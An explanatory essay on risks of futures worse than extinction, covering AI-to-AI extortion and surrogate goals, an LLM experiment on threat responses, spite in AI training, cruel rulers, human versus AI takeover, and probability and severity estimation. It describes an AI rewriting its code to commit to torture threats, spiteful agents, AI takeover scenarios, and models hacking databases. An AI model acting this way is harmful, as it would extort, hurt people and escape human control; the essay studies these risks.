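*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum, argues that deliberate harm will probably make up a growing share of all harm. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen greatly since 1800 because people gained control over nature. In a civilisation with almost complete control, what happens would depend mostly on what powerful agents want. Factory farming fits this argument poorly, because it grew with technology even though nobody set out to hurt the animals.

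### Threats between powerful agents

Someone who makes a threat promises to do something harmful unless they get what they want. Carrying out the threat usually leaves them worse off, and they would have no interest in doing the harmful thing if they weren't using it as a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market.

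In a larger version with invented payoffs, an AI called Steward holds human values and controls enough resources for a flourishing future worth 100. A second AI, Rival, wants resources and is indifferent to suffering. It demands 30% of Steward's resources and threatens to fill its own computers with tormented simulated people if Steward refuses. Running the simulations would lower Rival's payoff by 5.

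| Outcome | Value by human standards | Gain for Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Steward pays | 70 | 30 |
| Steward refuses and Rival backs down | 100 | 0 |
| Steward refuses and Rival carries out the threat | −500 | −5 |

If Steward refuses, Rival does better by backing down, because torturing people would leave it 5 worse off. If Steward knows this, it will ignore the threat. So Rival has a reason to commit itself in advance, for instance by rewriting its own code so that it must follow through. Steward then has to choose between payoffs of 70 and −500, so it should give in. If it does, Rival gets 30 without torturing anyone.

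That plan fails if the two AIs misjudge each other. Steward can't be sure that the commitment is real, and paying is better only if it thinks the chance of torture is above 5%. (At exactly 5%, refusing is worth 95 − 25 = 70, the same as paying.) Steward may also have committed itself never to pay, to discourage threats. Rival gains on average from a commitment if the chance that Steward pays is above one in seven.

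Suppose AIs like Steward give in to the threat 80% of the time. Rival's average gain is then 24 − 1 = 23, so the threat is worth making. By human standards the average result is 56 − 100 = −44, which is worse than certain extinction, even though neither AI had the goal of making anyone suffer.

Very capable AIs would have good reason to avoid this outcome, because a deal would leave both sides better off. But DiGiovanni expects the known causes of conflict between rational people to apply to AIs too. If AIs could read each other's code, Steward would no longer mistake a real commitment for a bluff. Rival could also prove its commitment more easily, which could make threats more attractive.

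Steward is a target for this kind of threat because it holds human values. If Steward only wanted paperclips, Rival would threaten to destroy paperclips instead, and nobody would suffer. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* makes a similar point about AIs that learn their goals by inferring what people want. Someone extorting such an AI would look for the most effective way to violate those preferences, such as killing people. This is another way partial success at alignment can be more dangerous than complete failure.

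### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy would let the extortionist make threats that do no harm if carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post in 2017. Yudkowsky's decoy paper is a version of this idea.

Baumann's example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Steward's designers could make it as averse to the existence of such a sphere as it is to the torture. If making the sphere also reduces Rival's payoff by 5, Rival can threaten to make one instead of threatening torture. Steward still gives in 80% of the time, and Rival still gains 23 on average. In the other 20% of cases, Rival only makes a sphere, and the future is still worth 100. The average by human standards rises from −44 to 56 +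 20 = 76.

Steward still loses resources to extortion, so surrogate goals solve only part of the problem. They are also hard to get right.

The first difficulty is deciding how much Steward should care about the sphere. If Steward paid to prevent a sphere only 20% of the time, Rival's average gain would drop from 23 to 2, and Rival would go back to threatening people. If Steward cared too much, extortion would become more profitable and more common. Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats exactly as profitable as before, but better mining technology, for example, could upset that balance by making platinum spheres much cheaper to produce.

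Even with a perfect balance, Rival has no reason to threaten the sphere rather than people. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less willing to pay when the threat is against people. But a careless extortionist might not know about the sphere, and might carry out a threat that Steward would otherwise have paid to prevent. Rival might also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests having the AI treat larger spheres as worse, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger one.

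Rival also has to believe that Steward cares about spheres. Once Steward does care, it has an incentive to hide this, because anyone who finds out can use it against Steward. Rival would be easier to convince if the goal were built in from the start and announced, or if other AIs could check by simulating Steward.

Surrogate goals are even harder to get right with many agents. Baumann imagines that Alice and her relatives all want her to live, but each chooses a different surrogate goal. An extortionist may then prefer threatening to kill Alice, which puts pressure on the whole family, to threatening her surrogate goal, which puts pressure only on her. The relatives would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, but each might gain by choosing a different one.

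Yudkowsky's objection to his own decoy applies here too, since an AI that dreads spheres would have a reason to remove that dread. Baumann replies that the designers could also make it care about keeping its current goals. Alternatively, the AI could use updateless decision theory, choosing the best overall policy for responding to situations and sticking to it. If that policy includes taking threats about spheres seriously, the AI will do so without any change to its goals.

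### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a harmless threat just as they would to a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one of them, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario had three versions:

- a normal threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant
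- a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of the company's own money
- a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas

The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the normal threats, usually with 20 answers per scenario. They then tried four ways of getting it to give in to the surrogate threats equally often. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea, and the second was fine-tuning the model on suitable answers. In the third, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as a normal threat, and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

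Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, which matters because an AI with a surrogate goal shouldn't waste effort on that goal when nobody is threatening anyone. In 1,216 further scenarios, the model could prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

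The experiment shows that developers can add this behaviour to a model fairly precisely, at least in simple cases. It provides much weaker evidence on whether surrogate goals would work between powerful AIs. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and they could only give in or refuse. No second AI had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe the model's surrogate goal.

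The models' ordinary behaviour also matched the theory poorly. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to get varied and sensible responses before they could test anything. An extortionist could make little use of game theory to predict how such a model would respond.

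### Spite in AI systems

Rival tortures people only if it has committed itself to doing so, but a spiteful AI might torture them without any such commitment. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Their definition includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

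Suppose instead that Rival is slightly spiteful and gains 1 point for every 100 that Steward loses. If Steward refuses to pay, torture lowers Steward's score from 100 to −500, so Rival gains 6 points and loses 5 by carrying it out. Rival will now carry out the threat even if it hasn't committed to doing so. It would also gain slightly by torturing people after Steward had paid, so Steward would have little reason to pay.

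Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could produce spite:

- *As a commitment.* Other agents give way to an AI that they expect to fight at any cost, so a spiteful AI may score better.
- *As a route to high scores.* If developers keep whichever agent comes first, an agent can win by lowering everyone else's score.
- *By imitation.* An AI may learn from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
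- *By bad generalisation.* An AI may learn a reasonable habit, such as punishing cheats, and take it much too far.

Training might fail to correct an excessive punishment because nobody triggers it. If every agent cooperates because it fears endless retaliation, the retaliation never happens, so it never lowers anyone's score.

The proposed remedies would take fairly little effort. Developers could select agents by their absolute scores, replace some zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vengeful examples out of the training data. But an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit, so testers would need to distinguish spite from justified punishment. Macé and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the changes would last. The remedies matter most if alignment fails, and nobody can yet predict how the habits an AI learns early in training would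 affect its later goals if it became misaligned.

Existing chatbots provide only weak evidence of spite, because they give up nothing by making nasty remarks. DiGiovanni cites Bing's chatbot as an example of an AI that imitated human vengefulness. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which found that the personas of language models can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil". The paper suggests that making a persona evil during training might make it less evil afterwards. A better test of spite would be a game in which the model had to give up some of its own points to hurt another player, with no later benefit.

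### Cruel and fanatical rulers

Some humans already want others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who score very high on at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people with little regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to fit this description. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

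Such people may be more likely than others to gain power, because several of these traits involve an obsession with it and may help in getting it. Althaus and Baumann expect them to make more threats, ignore warnings that an AI is unsafe, and perhaps use AI to create suffering on an unprecedented scale. They suggest screening candidates for powerful positions, but the most dangerous people would be good at hiding their traits, and clever people can lie on questionnaires. One alternative is to ask former associates about the candidate.

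Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of their evidence is weak. It is hard to assess the personality of someone long dead, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* takes up the last of these explanations. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It attributes 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, to fanatical actors. The classifications are debatable, and deaths are a crude measure of suffering. The essay gives the example of North Korea, which has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but kept most of its 26 million inhabitants in misery.

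The essay's most striking evidence is a survey of 1,084 people in which some respondents took all three of these positions:

- If there is no hell, humanity ought to build one where evil people are tormented without end.
- Evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever".
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

The share was 11–14% in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If the sample was evenly divided, each country's figure is based on about 180 people. Endorsing hell in a survey is also easy, and many of these people might change their minds if they had to watch the suffering. But the answers suggest that the wish for endless punishment isn't confined to a few sadists.

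Fanatics could also cause more suffering than sadists. A ruler who enjoys watching torture can be satisfied with a few victims, but one who thinks justice requires torture will want to punish everyone who is guilty. A future in which one per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, were tormented while everyone else flourished would be horrifying, but on the total-value test it would be worse than extinction only if one tormented life outweighed 99 good ones. However, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that fanatics may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer, and a future in which they punished most of humanity would be far worse than extinction on the same test.

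Fanatics start from a weak position. The essay on fanaticism identifies only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 0.5% of the world's GDP. Dogmatism also tends to slow science, as when the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics". These disadvantages would matter much less if fanatics stole a powerful AI or took over a country that had one. Even a small group might no longer need a state if it had an AI that did whatever it asked.

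### Is human takeover worse than AI takeover?

A human who seized power with an obedient AI might be a worse ruler than an AI that seized power for itself. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note.

He first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AIs. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AIs to be helpful and kind and can watch them far more closely than society watches people. Current models are also more patient and honest than most humans. But the relevant comparison is between the humans and AIs that would actually seize power, and both would probably be worse than average.

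We know much less about the possible values of AIs than about those of humans, and an AI takeover would mean that alignment had failed badly. Davidson replies that it would mainly show that the AI wasn't obedient, and that its other values might still be decent. A human takeover would tend to select for ruthless people, some of them sadistic or vengeful, and Davidson thinks AIs are less likely to be either. He adds that a human who didn't take an AI's advice might blunder into disasters over threats or simulations that a very capable AI would avoid.

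His main doubt concerns how companies will train future systems. If most training consists of automated tasks that reward productivity, an AI that took over might care about finishing projects on time and little else. It could then waste most of the future. Compared with extinction, however, a wasted future is worth about zero, which is much better than a future run by a sadist.

Most dictators might be selfish without being sadistic. Davidson notes that people with dark traits often mistreat others because they gain from it, and a world leader with extremely advanced technology would have less to gain. Machines that did all the work better than people would also remove the economic reason for servitude. If it cost almost nothing to make everyone rich, even a fairly selfish ruler might do so, perhaps in return for constant praise.

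But a ruler who wants to dominate people can't replace them with machines. Kings demanded bows and titles that had no economic use, and a ruler with robot servants might still want human ones. In a forum comment, Althaus agrees that contests over status could become more common as scarcity declines. People might also disagree more about basic values than about how to create jobs. Neither problem goes away when everyone is rich. Still, ritual humiliation in a life of luxury would be much better than torture, and most people would probably prefer it to death.

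So human takeover could be better than AI takeover in most cases and still be worse on average. Suppose life under a selfish but mild ruler is worth 30, life under a cruel one is worth −500, and an AI takeover leaves an empty world worth 0. Human takeover is then worse on average if the chance of a cruel ruler is above about 5.7%. If the AI takeover also had a 1% chance of an outcome worth −500, the threshold would rise to 6.6%.

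A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had earlier considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The two sides could agree about the typical dictator and disagree only about how likely a very cruel one is.

### How long a tyranny could last

Past tyrannies have ended, or at least softened, in several ways. Advanced AI could weaken each of them.

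| What happened | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies won a war | Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| The economy failed and internal pressure grew | The Soviet Union | AI workers could keep the economy going, and AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised |
| The army changed sides | Romania in 1989 | Obedient machines could replace soldiers and police |
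| The ruler died and successors changed course | China after Mao | The ruler could live on as an uploaded mind or leave an AI in charge |

Althaus and Baumann discuss the last possibility. If Hitler or Stalin had had an obedient superintelligence and a way to upload his mind, he might have ruled forever with nobody to restrain him. Even without uploading, a ruler could give an AI fixed instructions. DiGiovanni points out that an AI with stable goals will try to ensure that its successors share them. Such an AI could enforce its instructions itself, without relying on later generations as a constitution does.

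Permanent rule would still be difficult, because the AI would have to stay obedient for thousands of years and the rulers would have to keep any rival from catching up. The essay on fanaticism also considers a future in which several powers survive and fanatics permanently control only part of the universe. That future need not be worse than extinction if people elsewhere flourished.

An immortal ruler might also become less cruel. Davidson suggests that dictators could behave better once their power was secure, and over a million years even a vengeful one might tire of punishing people. But fanatics regard doubt as evil, so they might order the AI at the start to ignore any later plea for mercy, including their own.

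## Estimating how likely these outcomes are

A probability given for an outcome worse than extinction is a degree of belief, because no AI has ever had the power to cause one and so there are no past cases to count. Someone who says 1% thinks the outcome is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of 100.

A rough ranking of outcomes by probability is sometimes enough. Beard points out that policymakers may only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another, whereas insurers may need to know how probable each one is. But a ranking isn't enough for an expected-value calculation. An outcome a hundred times less likely than extinction can still matter more if it is bad enough, so a user needs to know at least the order of magnitude of each probability.

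Forecasters also need to state the conditions and time frame of an estimate. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 1% chance of permanent misery *given a takeover*, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall probability of permanent misery. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. If the risk is constant, 30% over five centuries is about the same as 7% per century, though it sounds far worse.

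### The estimates that exist

Few published estimates exist for the probability of outcomes worse than extinction. The forum post *How likely are "s-risks" (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI* asks whether anyone has tried to put even rough numbers on such outcomes. DiGiovanni (2023) says only that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes "p(doom)" for lumping together several different fears, and separates them into seven layers. It multiplies out probabilities for some of the layers but gives none for the last, in which AI tortures people, on the grounds that discussing it in detail would make it more likely. Whether or not that is true, this attitude would help explain why estimates are so hard to find.

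There are many more estimates of existential risk in general, and Aird (2020) collected dozens of them in a public database. They cover the risk of extinction, the risk of existential catastrophe, and how much some danger reduces the expected value of the future. The table compares DiGiovanni's statement with five of the estimates for AI. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris work on AI alignment, and James Fodor was responding to Ord.

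| Estimate | What it measures | Figure | Outcomes worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks compared with extinction | "Much less likely" | Measured directly |
| Christiano, 2019 | Expected value lost through failure to align AI | About 10% | Included, in proportion to their badness |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | About 10% | Folded |
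| Shlegeris, 2020 | AI-induced existential catastrophe | 50% | Folded |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential risk from unaligned AI over 100 years, by one pathway | 0.05% | Folded |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% (median) | Only those in which all humans die |

Shlegeris's figure is a thousand times Fodor's, partly because they were estimating different things. Aird warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what an estimate refers to, and that the estimates aren't independent, since many of these people had talked to each other. The people giving the estimates also don't claim much precision. Christiano said he had made up his 10% and would give different numbers if asked again.

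Christiano's figure is still interesting because it expresses risk as a share of the future's expected value. A 10% loss could mean a 10% chance of extinction in place of a good future. It could also mean a 1% chance of an outcome nine times as bad as the good future is good, because that outcome would lose the good future's value and then nine times as much again. The estimate therefore takes account of outcomes worse than extinction, but we can't tell from it how likely they are. According to a remark in *Database of existential risk estimates*, the post that accompanies the database, few people have framed their estimates as a share of the future's moral value.

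None of these figures can be used directly as an estimate for the tier. Those that combine several outcomes give an upper limit on the probability of the outcomes they cover, and for other outcomes we have only arguments.

### Why the chance might be tiny

The share of possible AI goals that lead to hellish outcomes may be a poor guide to the share of likely mistakes in setting those goals that do. Most goals an AI could have don't involve how minds feel, so few would lead to such outcomes. If AIs got their goals at random, this would be nearly decisive evidence that hellish outcomes are unlikely. But developers are aiming for goals that closely resemble the bad ones. Similarly, very few strings of letters are English sentences, yet a typing error in an English sentence often produces another one, sometimes with the opposite meaning.

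*Varieties of Doom* cites, from memory, a reply by Yudkowsky that our attempts at alignment won't come close enough to succeeding to produce an AI with a feeling as human as spite. The essay counters that Bing's vengeful chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, already exists. However, a chatbot's nasty remarks are only weak evidence of spite.

In 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill made a different argument for optimism, which is that people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom bad things. Parents want their children to be happy and need no further reason. Most people who cause suffering want something else, such as money, power or safety, and would take it without the suffering if they could. We should therefore expect much more deliberate good than deliberate evil as technology gives people more of what they want.

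The asymmetry is a strong reason to think that the best possible future is more likely than the worst, because either would probably take deliberate effort. It is a weaker reason to think that the future won't have negative value overall, because side effects can make it negative even if nobody wants them.

Retribution also fits the asymmetry poorly, because people who want wrongdoers to be tormented, like some of those in the survey about hell, want suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni suggests that such feelings may not be a fluke, because they have been common throughout history, and that they could persist unless people argue against them. An optimist can reply that most retributivists want limited punishment for a few people, and that a society can be quite vengeful and still contain far more good than bad.

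Long-run trends also give some support for optimism. DiGiovanni cites rising human health and life satisfaction, and the growing range of beings that people care about. If those trends continue, future people may get rid of most severe suffering without any special effort. However, most of the people who benefited from these trends had some say in how society ran, or had allies who did, and digital workers may have neither.

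### Why it might be higher

Several routes lead to outcomes worse than extinction, and although each may be improbable, they don't all depend on the same failure. Perfect alignment would prevent sign flips but would help a cruel ruler. Getting rid of cruel rulers wouldn't stop an AI from running simulations that contain suffering to improve its forecasts. An argument that rules out one route therefore doesn't rule out most of the others.

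Suffering as a by-product of other goals also has precedents in slavery and factory farming. Slavery is now illegal everywhere and cultivated meat may one day replace factory farming, which could justify a lower estimate. But abolition took campaigns, revolts and wars, and these might not work against an AI with fixed goals and complete control.

One way to estimate probabilities from precedents is to use *reference classes*, which are groups of past events that resemble the one in question. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does this for major AI disasters, using dozens or hundreds of classes. You find how often the bad result happened in each class, then take a weighted average, with less weight on the classes that seem less relevant.

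The choice of average can affect the estimate as much as the history does. Suppose one reference class gives a chance of 10% and another gives 0.001%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Freitas Groff reports both kinds of average.

Another problem is that many classes would give a chance of exactly zero, because no past invention has made the world as a whole worse than an empty one, at least if only humans count. Freitas Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. That is sensible, since a short record can't prove that something is impossible, but for this tier nearly the whole estimate would then come from the few classes that contain cases. Anyone who counts farmed animals could get a very different answer from the same history.

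DiGiovanni lists the lack of direct evidence for s-risks among the reasons to think them very improbable. But if such outcomes require superintelligence, we would not have seen any yet, even if they were quite likely to follow it.

### A chain for each route

A more transparent method is to write down what has to happen for each route to end below extinction, estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For a route with four steps,

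P(route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

The estimate for the tier is the sum of the estimates for its three routes: near misses, by-products and deliberate harm. Natural suffering on other planets, DiGiovanni's last category, can be left out if it would exist with or without humans. A future that belongs to two routes should be counted only under its main one.

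The numbers below are invented to show the method. All of them assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

| Step | Near miss | By-product | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builders try to give an AI human values in full: 50% | An agent indifferent to some minds' suffering controls vast resources: 30% | An agent with great power wants to torment minds, or gains by threatening to: 10% |
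| 2 | They nearly succeed, with an error about what is good or bad for minds: 10% | The minds it could use are able to suffer: 50% | It carries this out on a huge scale: 10% |
| 3 | Nobody corrects the error in time: 10% | Using minds that suffer is the cheapest way to get what it wants: 10% | Nobody stops it: 30% |
| 4 | The bad in the whole future outweighs the good: 10% | The bad outweighs the good: 20% | The bad outweighs the good: 50% |
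| **Product** | **0.05%** | **0.3%** | **0.15%** |

The total is 0.5%. More than half of it comes from the by-product route, whose third step is the chance that suffering minds are the option that takes the fewest resources. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether that chance is 1%, 10% or nearly 100%. At 1% the total falls to 0.23%, and at 100% it rises to 3.2%, about 14 times as high. A tenfold change in the third step of the near-miss route has much less effect, raising the total to at most 0.95%.

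If you think 1%, 10% and 100% are equally plausible for that step, the figure to use is their average, 37%, rather than the middle value. That gives a total of about 1.3%. People who use their "best guess" at every step of a chain will often get too low a total, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

Unlike the first three steps, the fourth depends on ethics as well as facts. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh torture would set it close to 100% in every column, which makes the total 2.3%. Publishing the product of the first three steps separately lets readers apply their own view of how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

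Some forecasters distrust estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, partly because you can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%. The mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. If an AI has come close to learning human values but got them badly wrong without its builders noticing, the world is already unusual, and the remaining steps may be much more likely than they seem now.

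*Varieties of Doom* illustrates what can go wrong. It estimates the chance that AI successors would have each of six traits we value, such as consciousness, caring about others and getting bored. The estimates range from 80% to 99%, and multiplying them gives 46% for all six. It then multiplies the chances that each trait is missing and gets 0.00004% for a universe of paperclips with nothing of value.

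A commenter asked whether you can multiply the six estimates unless the traits are independent, and they may well not be. If one thing, such as a training method that produces very alien minds, would remove all six traits at once, the true figure could be as high as 1%, the essay's estimate of the chance that the least dispensable trait is missing. That is 25,000 times the published result, with no change to any of the six estimates. Other commenters objected that losing even one trait might remove nearly all the value, which would make a worthless future far more likely still.

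The same problem affects the three routes, because a careless race to build AI could make near misses, neglected digital workers and threats all more likely. Adding the three estimates is still correct if each is an average over careful and careless worlds. But someone who makes all three while imagining a fairly careful world will get too low a total. A chain also omits any route nobody has thought of, so a line for unknown routes is worth adding, even if its number is little more than a guess.

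Several people should fill in the chain before anyone relies on it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best way to estimate such risks, but recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For this tier, the reasons may be more useful than the final estimate, because they show whether people disagree about machine consciousness, politics or ethics.

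### What evidence should change the estimate

With a chain, you can decide in advance which step a new finding would affect.

| Finding | Step it affects | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed or distorted goals repeatedly get past checks before release | Near miss, step 3 | Up |
| A well-supported theory implies that software can't feel anything | By-product, step 2 | Down, though humans and animals could still suffer |
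| Systems do the same work equally well without anything that resembles distress | By-product, step 3 | Down |
| AI agents give up points in games just to hurt other players | Deliberate harm, step 1 | Up |
| Several countries set up effective checks on who can command powerful AI | Deliberate harm, steps 1 and 3 | Down |

How far an estimate should move depends on how much more likely the finding would be if the step were true than if it were false. Suppose agents accept losses to hurt other players, and you think this is three times as likely in worlds where a powerful agent will want to torment minds. The starting chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by three gives 1 to 3, or 25%. The deliberate route then rises from 0.15% to 0.375%, and the total from 0.5% to about 0.73%, so even a fairly dramatic experiment should change the total by less than half.

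*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revises a chain of this kind after a year of new evidence, though for AI doom in general. Its estimate of the chance that humans could identify and stop a misaligned AI rose from 20% to 30%. The chance of failing to stop it therefore fell from 80% to 70%, which would cut the final product by an eighth if nothing else changed. The essay also expresses less confidence than before that intelligence leads to moral goodness, because increasingly intelligent systems still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other people's databases.

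That last finding also bears slightly on the tier. It makes it less likely that a superintelligence would spare its workers out of kindness, which raises the probability of the first step of the by-product route. It provides almost no information about whether those workers could suffer or whether suffering would reduce the resources they need, and good answers to those two questions would change the estimate most.

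## Estimating how bad they are compared with extinction

If extinction is scored at zero, no future can be "ten times as bad as extinction", because ten times zero is still zero. The severity ratio *k* instead divides how far a bad future falls below extinction by how far the good future rises above it. With flourishing at 100 and permanent misery at −500, as in the earlier examples, *k* is 5. Compared with flourishing, misery is then a loss of 600 and extinction a loss of 100, so the loss from misery is 1 + *k* = 6 times as large.

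The ratio can also be far smaller than 1, as with the one-planet hell that scored −0.00001 on a scale set by whole galaxies.

### Four factors

To estimate *k*, it helps to break it into four parts:

*k* = *n* × *t* × *i* × *w*

The factor *n* is the number of suffering minds in the bad future divided by the number of happy minds in the good one. The factors *t* and *i* are the corresponding ratios for how long the experiences last and how intense they are. The last factor, *w*, is the moral weight of suffering, which is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one equally intense unit of suffering.

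Suppose that in the good future 10 billion people flourish for a million years, and in the bad one an AI runs a trillion minds in distress for just as long. If the feelings are equally intense and suffering gets no extra weight, *k* is 100. If suffering counts three times as much, *k* is 300. But if the good future also had a trillion happy minds, *k* would be 3 with that same weight. So the choice of good future can affect *k* more than any assumption about the bad one.

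Intensity describes how an experience feels, and weight describes how much it matters, but people easily count the same judgment under both. Someone who thinks torture is far worse than joy is good may enter high numbers for intensity and weight because of that one judgment.

### How health economists measure states worse than death

Health economics is the one field that routinely assigns numbers to states worse than death. It measures health in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so two years in a state worth 0.5 add up to one QALY. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it.

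The values often come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each of the five, which makes 243 possible states. Researchers ask members of the public to trade time against these states. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure, which they adapted from the first British study.

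For a state better than death, the respondent chooses between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health. If ten years with severe back pain seem exactly as good as six healthy years, the state is worth 0.6.

For a state worse than death, the choice is between dying immediately and living ten more years, first in the bad state and then for *x* years in full health. The worse the state, the more healthy years it takes to make the whole package as good as death. At that point the ten years are worth zero in total, so

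(10 − *x*) × *v* + *x* = 0, which gives *v* = −*x* / (10 − *x*)

where *v* is the value of the state. Bansback and colleagues measured time in three-month steps, so the lowest possible answer was −39. Someone who gave it thought that three months in the state would cancel out nine and three-quarter years of full health.

As most earlier studies had done, they then replaced each negative *v* with *v* / (1 − *v*), which is always above −1. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukaemia, used a cruder method and changed every value below −1 to −1.

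| Healthy years needed, out of ten | Raw value | Rescaled | Cut off at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

Without some adjustment, a few extreme answers would dominate the average. If nine people value a state at 0.5 and one values it at −39, the raw average is −3.45. After rescaling, it is 0.35, so the adjustment determines whether the group rates the state worse than death.

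The limit of −39 is also arbitrary, since it would have been −119 with one-month steps. Bansback and colleagues also left out people who rated four or all five of their states as worse than death, which 527 of the 2,033 people who finished the tasks had done. They reasonably took this as a possible sign that someone hadn't engaged with the task, but the rule also removes anyone who sincerely held that view.

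The worst state in the original British value set scores −0.594. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that about a third of the states in that set are negative, more than in any other country's. It also reports that another British measure, the SF-6D, has no negative states. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) gives the lowest values in two later sets, which use five levels instead of three: −0.285 for England and −0.567 for the new UK set. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, adopted the new UK set in August 2026.

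These sets use a newer task, which Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) designed in *Introducing the composite time trade-off* to measure negative values more consistently. For states worse than death, it adds ten healthy years to the start of both options, so that respondents have more time to trade away. But as Jakubczyk (2022) points out in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, respondents can't trade away more than those ten years. Someone who trades all ten gives the state a value of −1, whether she thinks it is exactly that bad or fifty times worse.

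Jakubczyk also shows that the method of averaging matters. If one person values a state at −1 and another at 0.5, the ordinary average is −0.25, which is worse than death. He argues that ordinary averaging gives too much influence to people with a wider range of values. When he gives everyone the same total range, the average becomes 0. With Polish data, the same change raises the average value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25.

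The floor of −0.594 comes partly from the method, and the questionnaire doesn't cover torture, so the figure doesn't show that the worst suffering is only about 0.6 times as bad as full health is good. An outcome scheme can create the same problem. If people score futures from −10 to +10 and the best future gets +10, no future can have a *k* above 1, however bad they think it is.

### Is the worst future as bad as the best one is good?

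The simplest position is symmetry, which gives the worst possible future a *k* of 1. Shulman (2012) argues for a version of it in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium"), and others designed to produce as much pain as possible ("dolorium"). By default, he expects them to be equally efficient, since pain and pleasure would place similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making.

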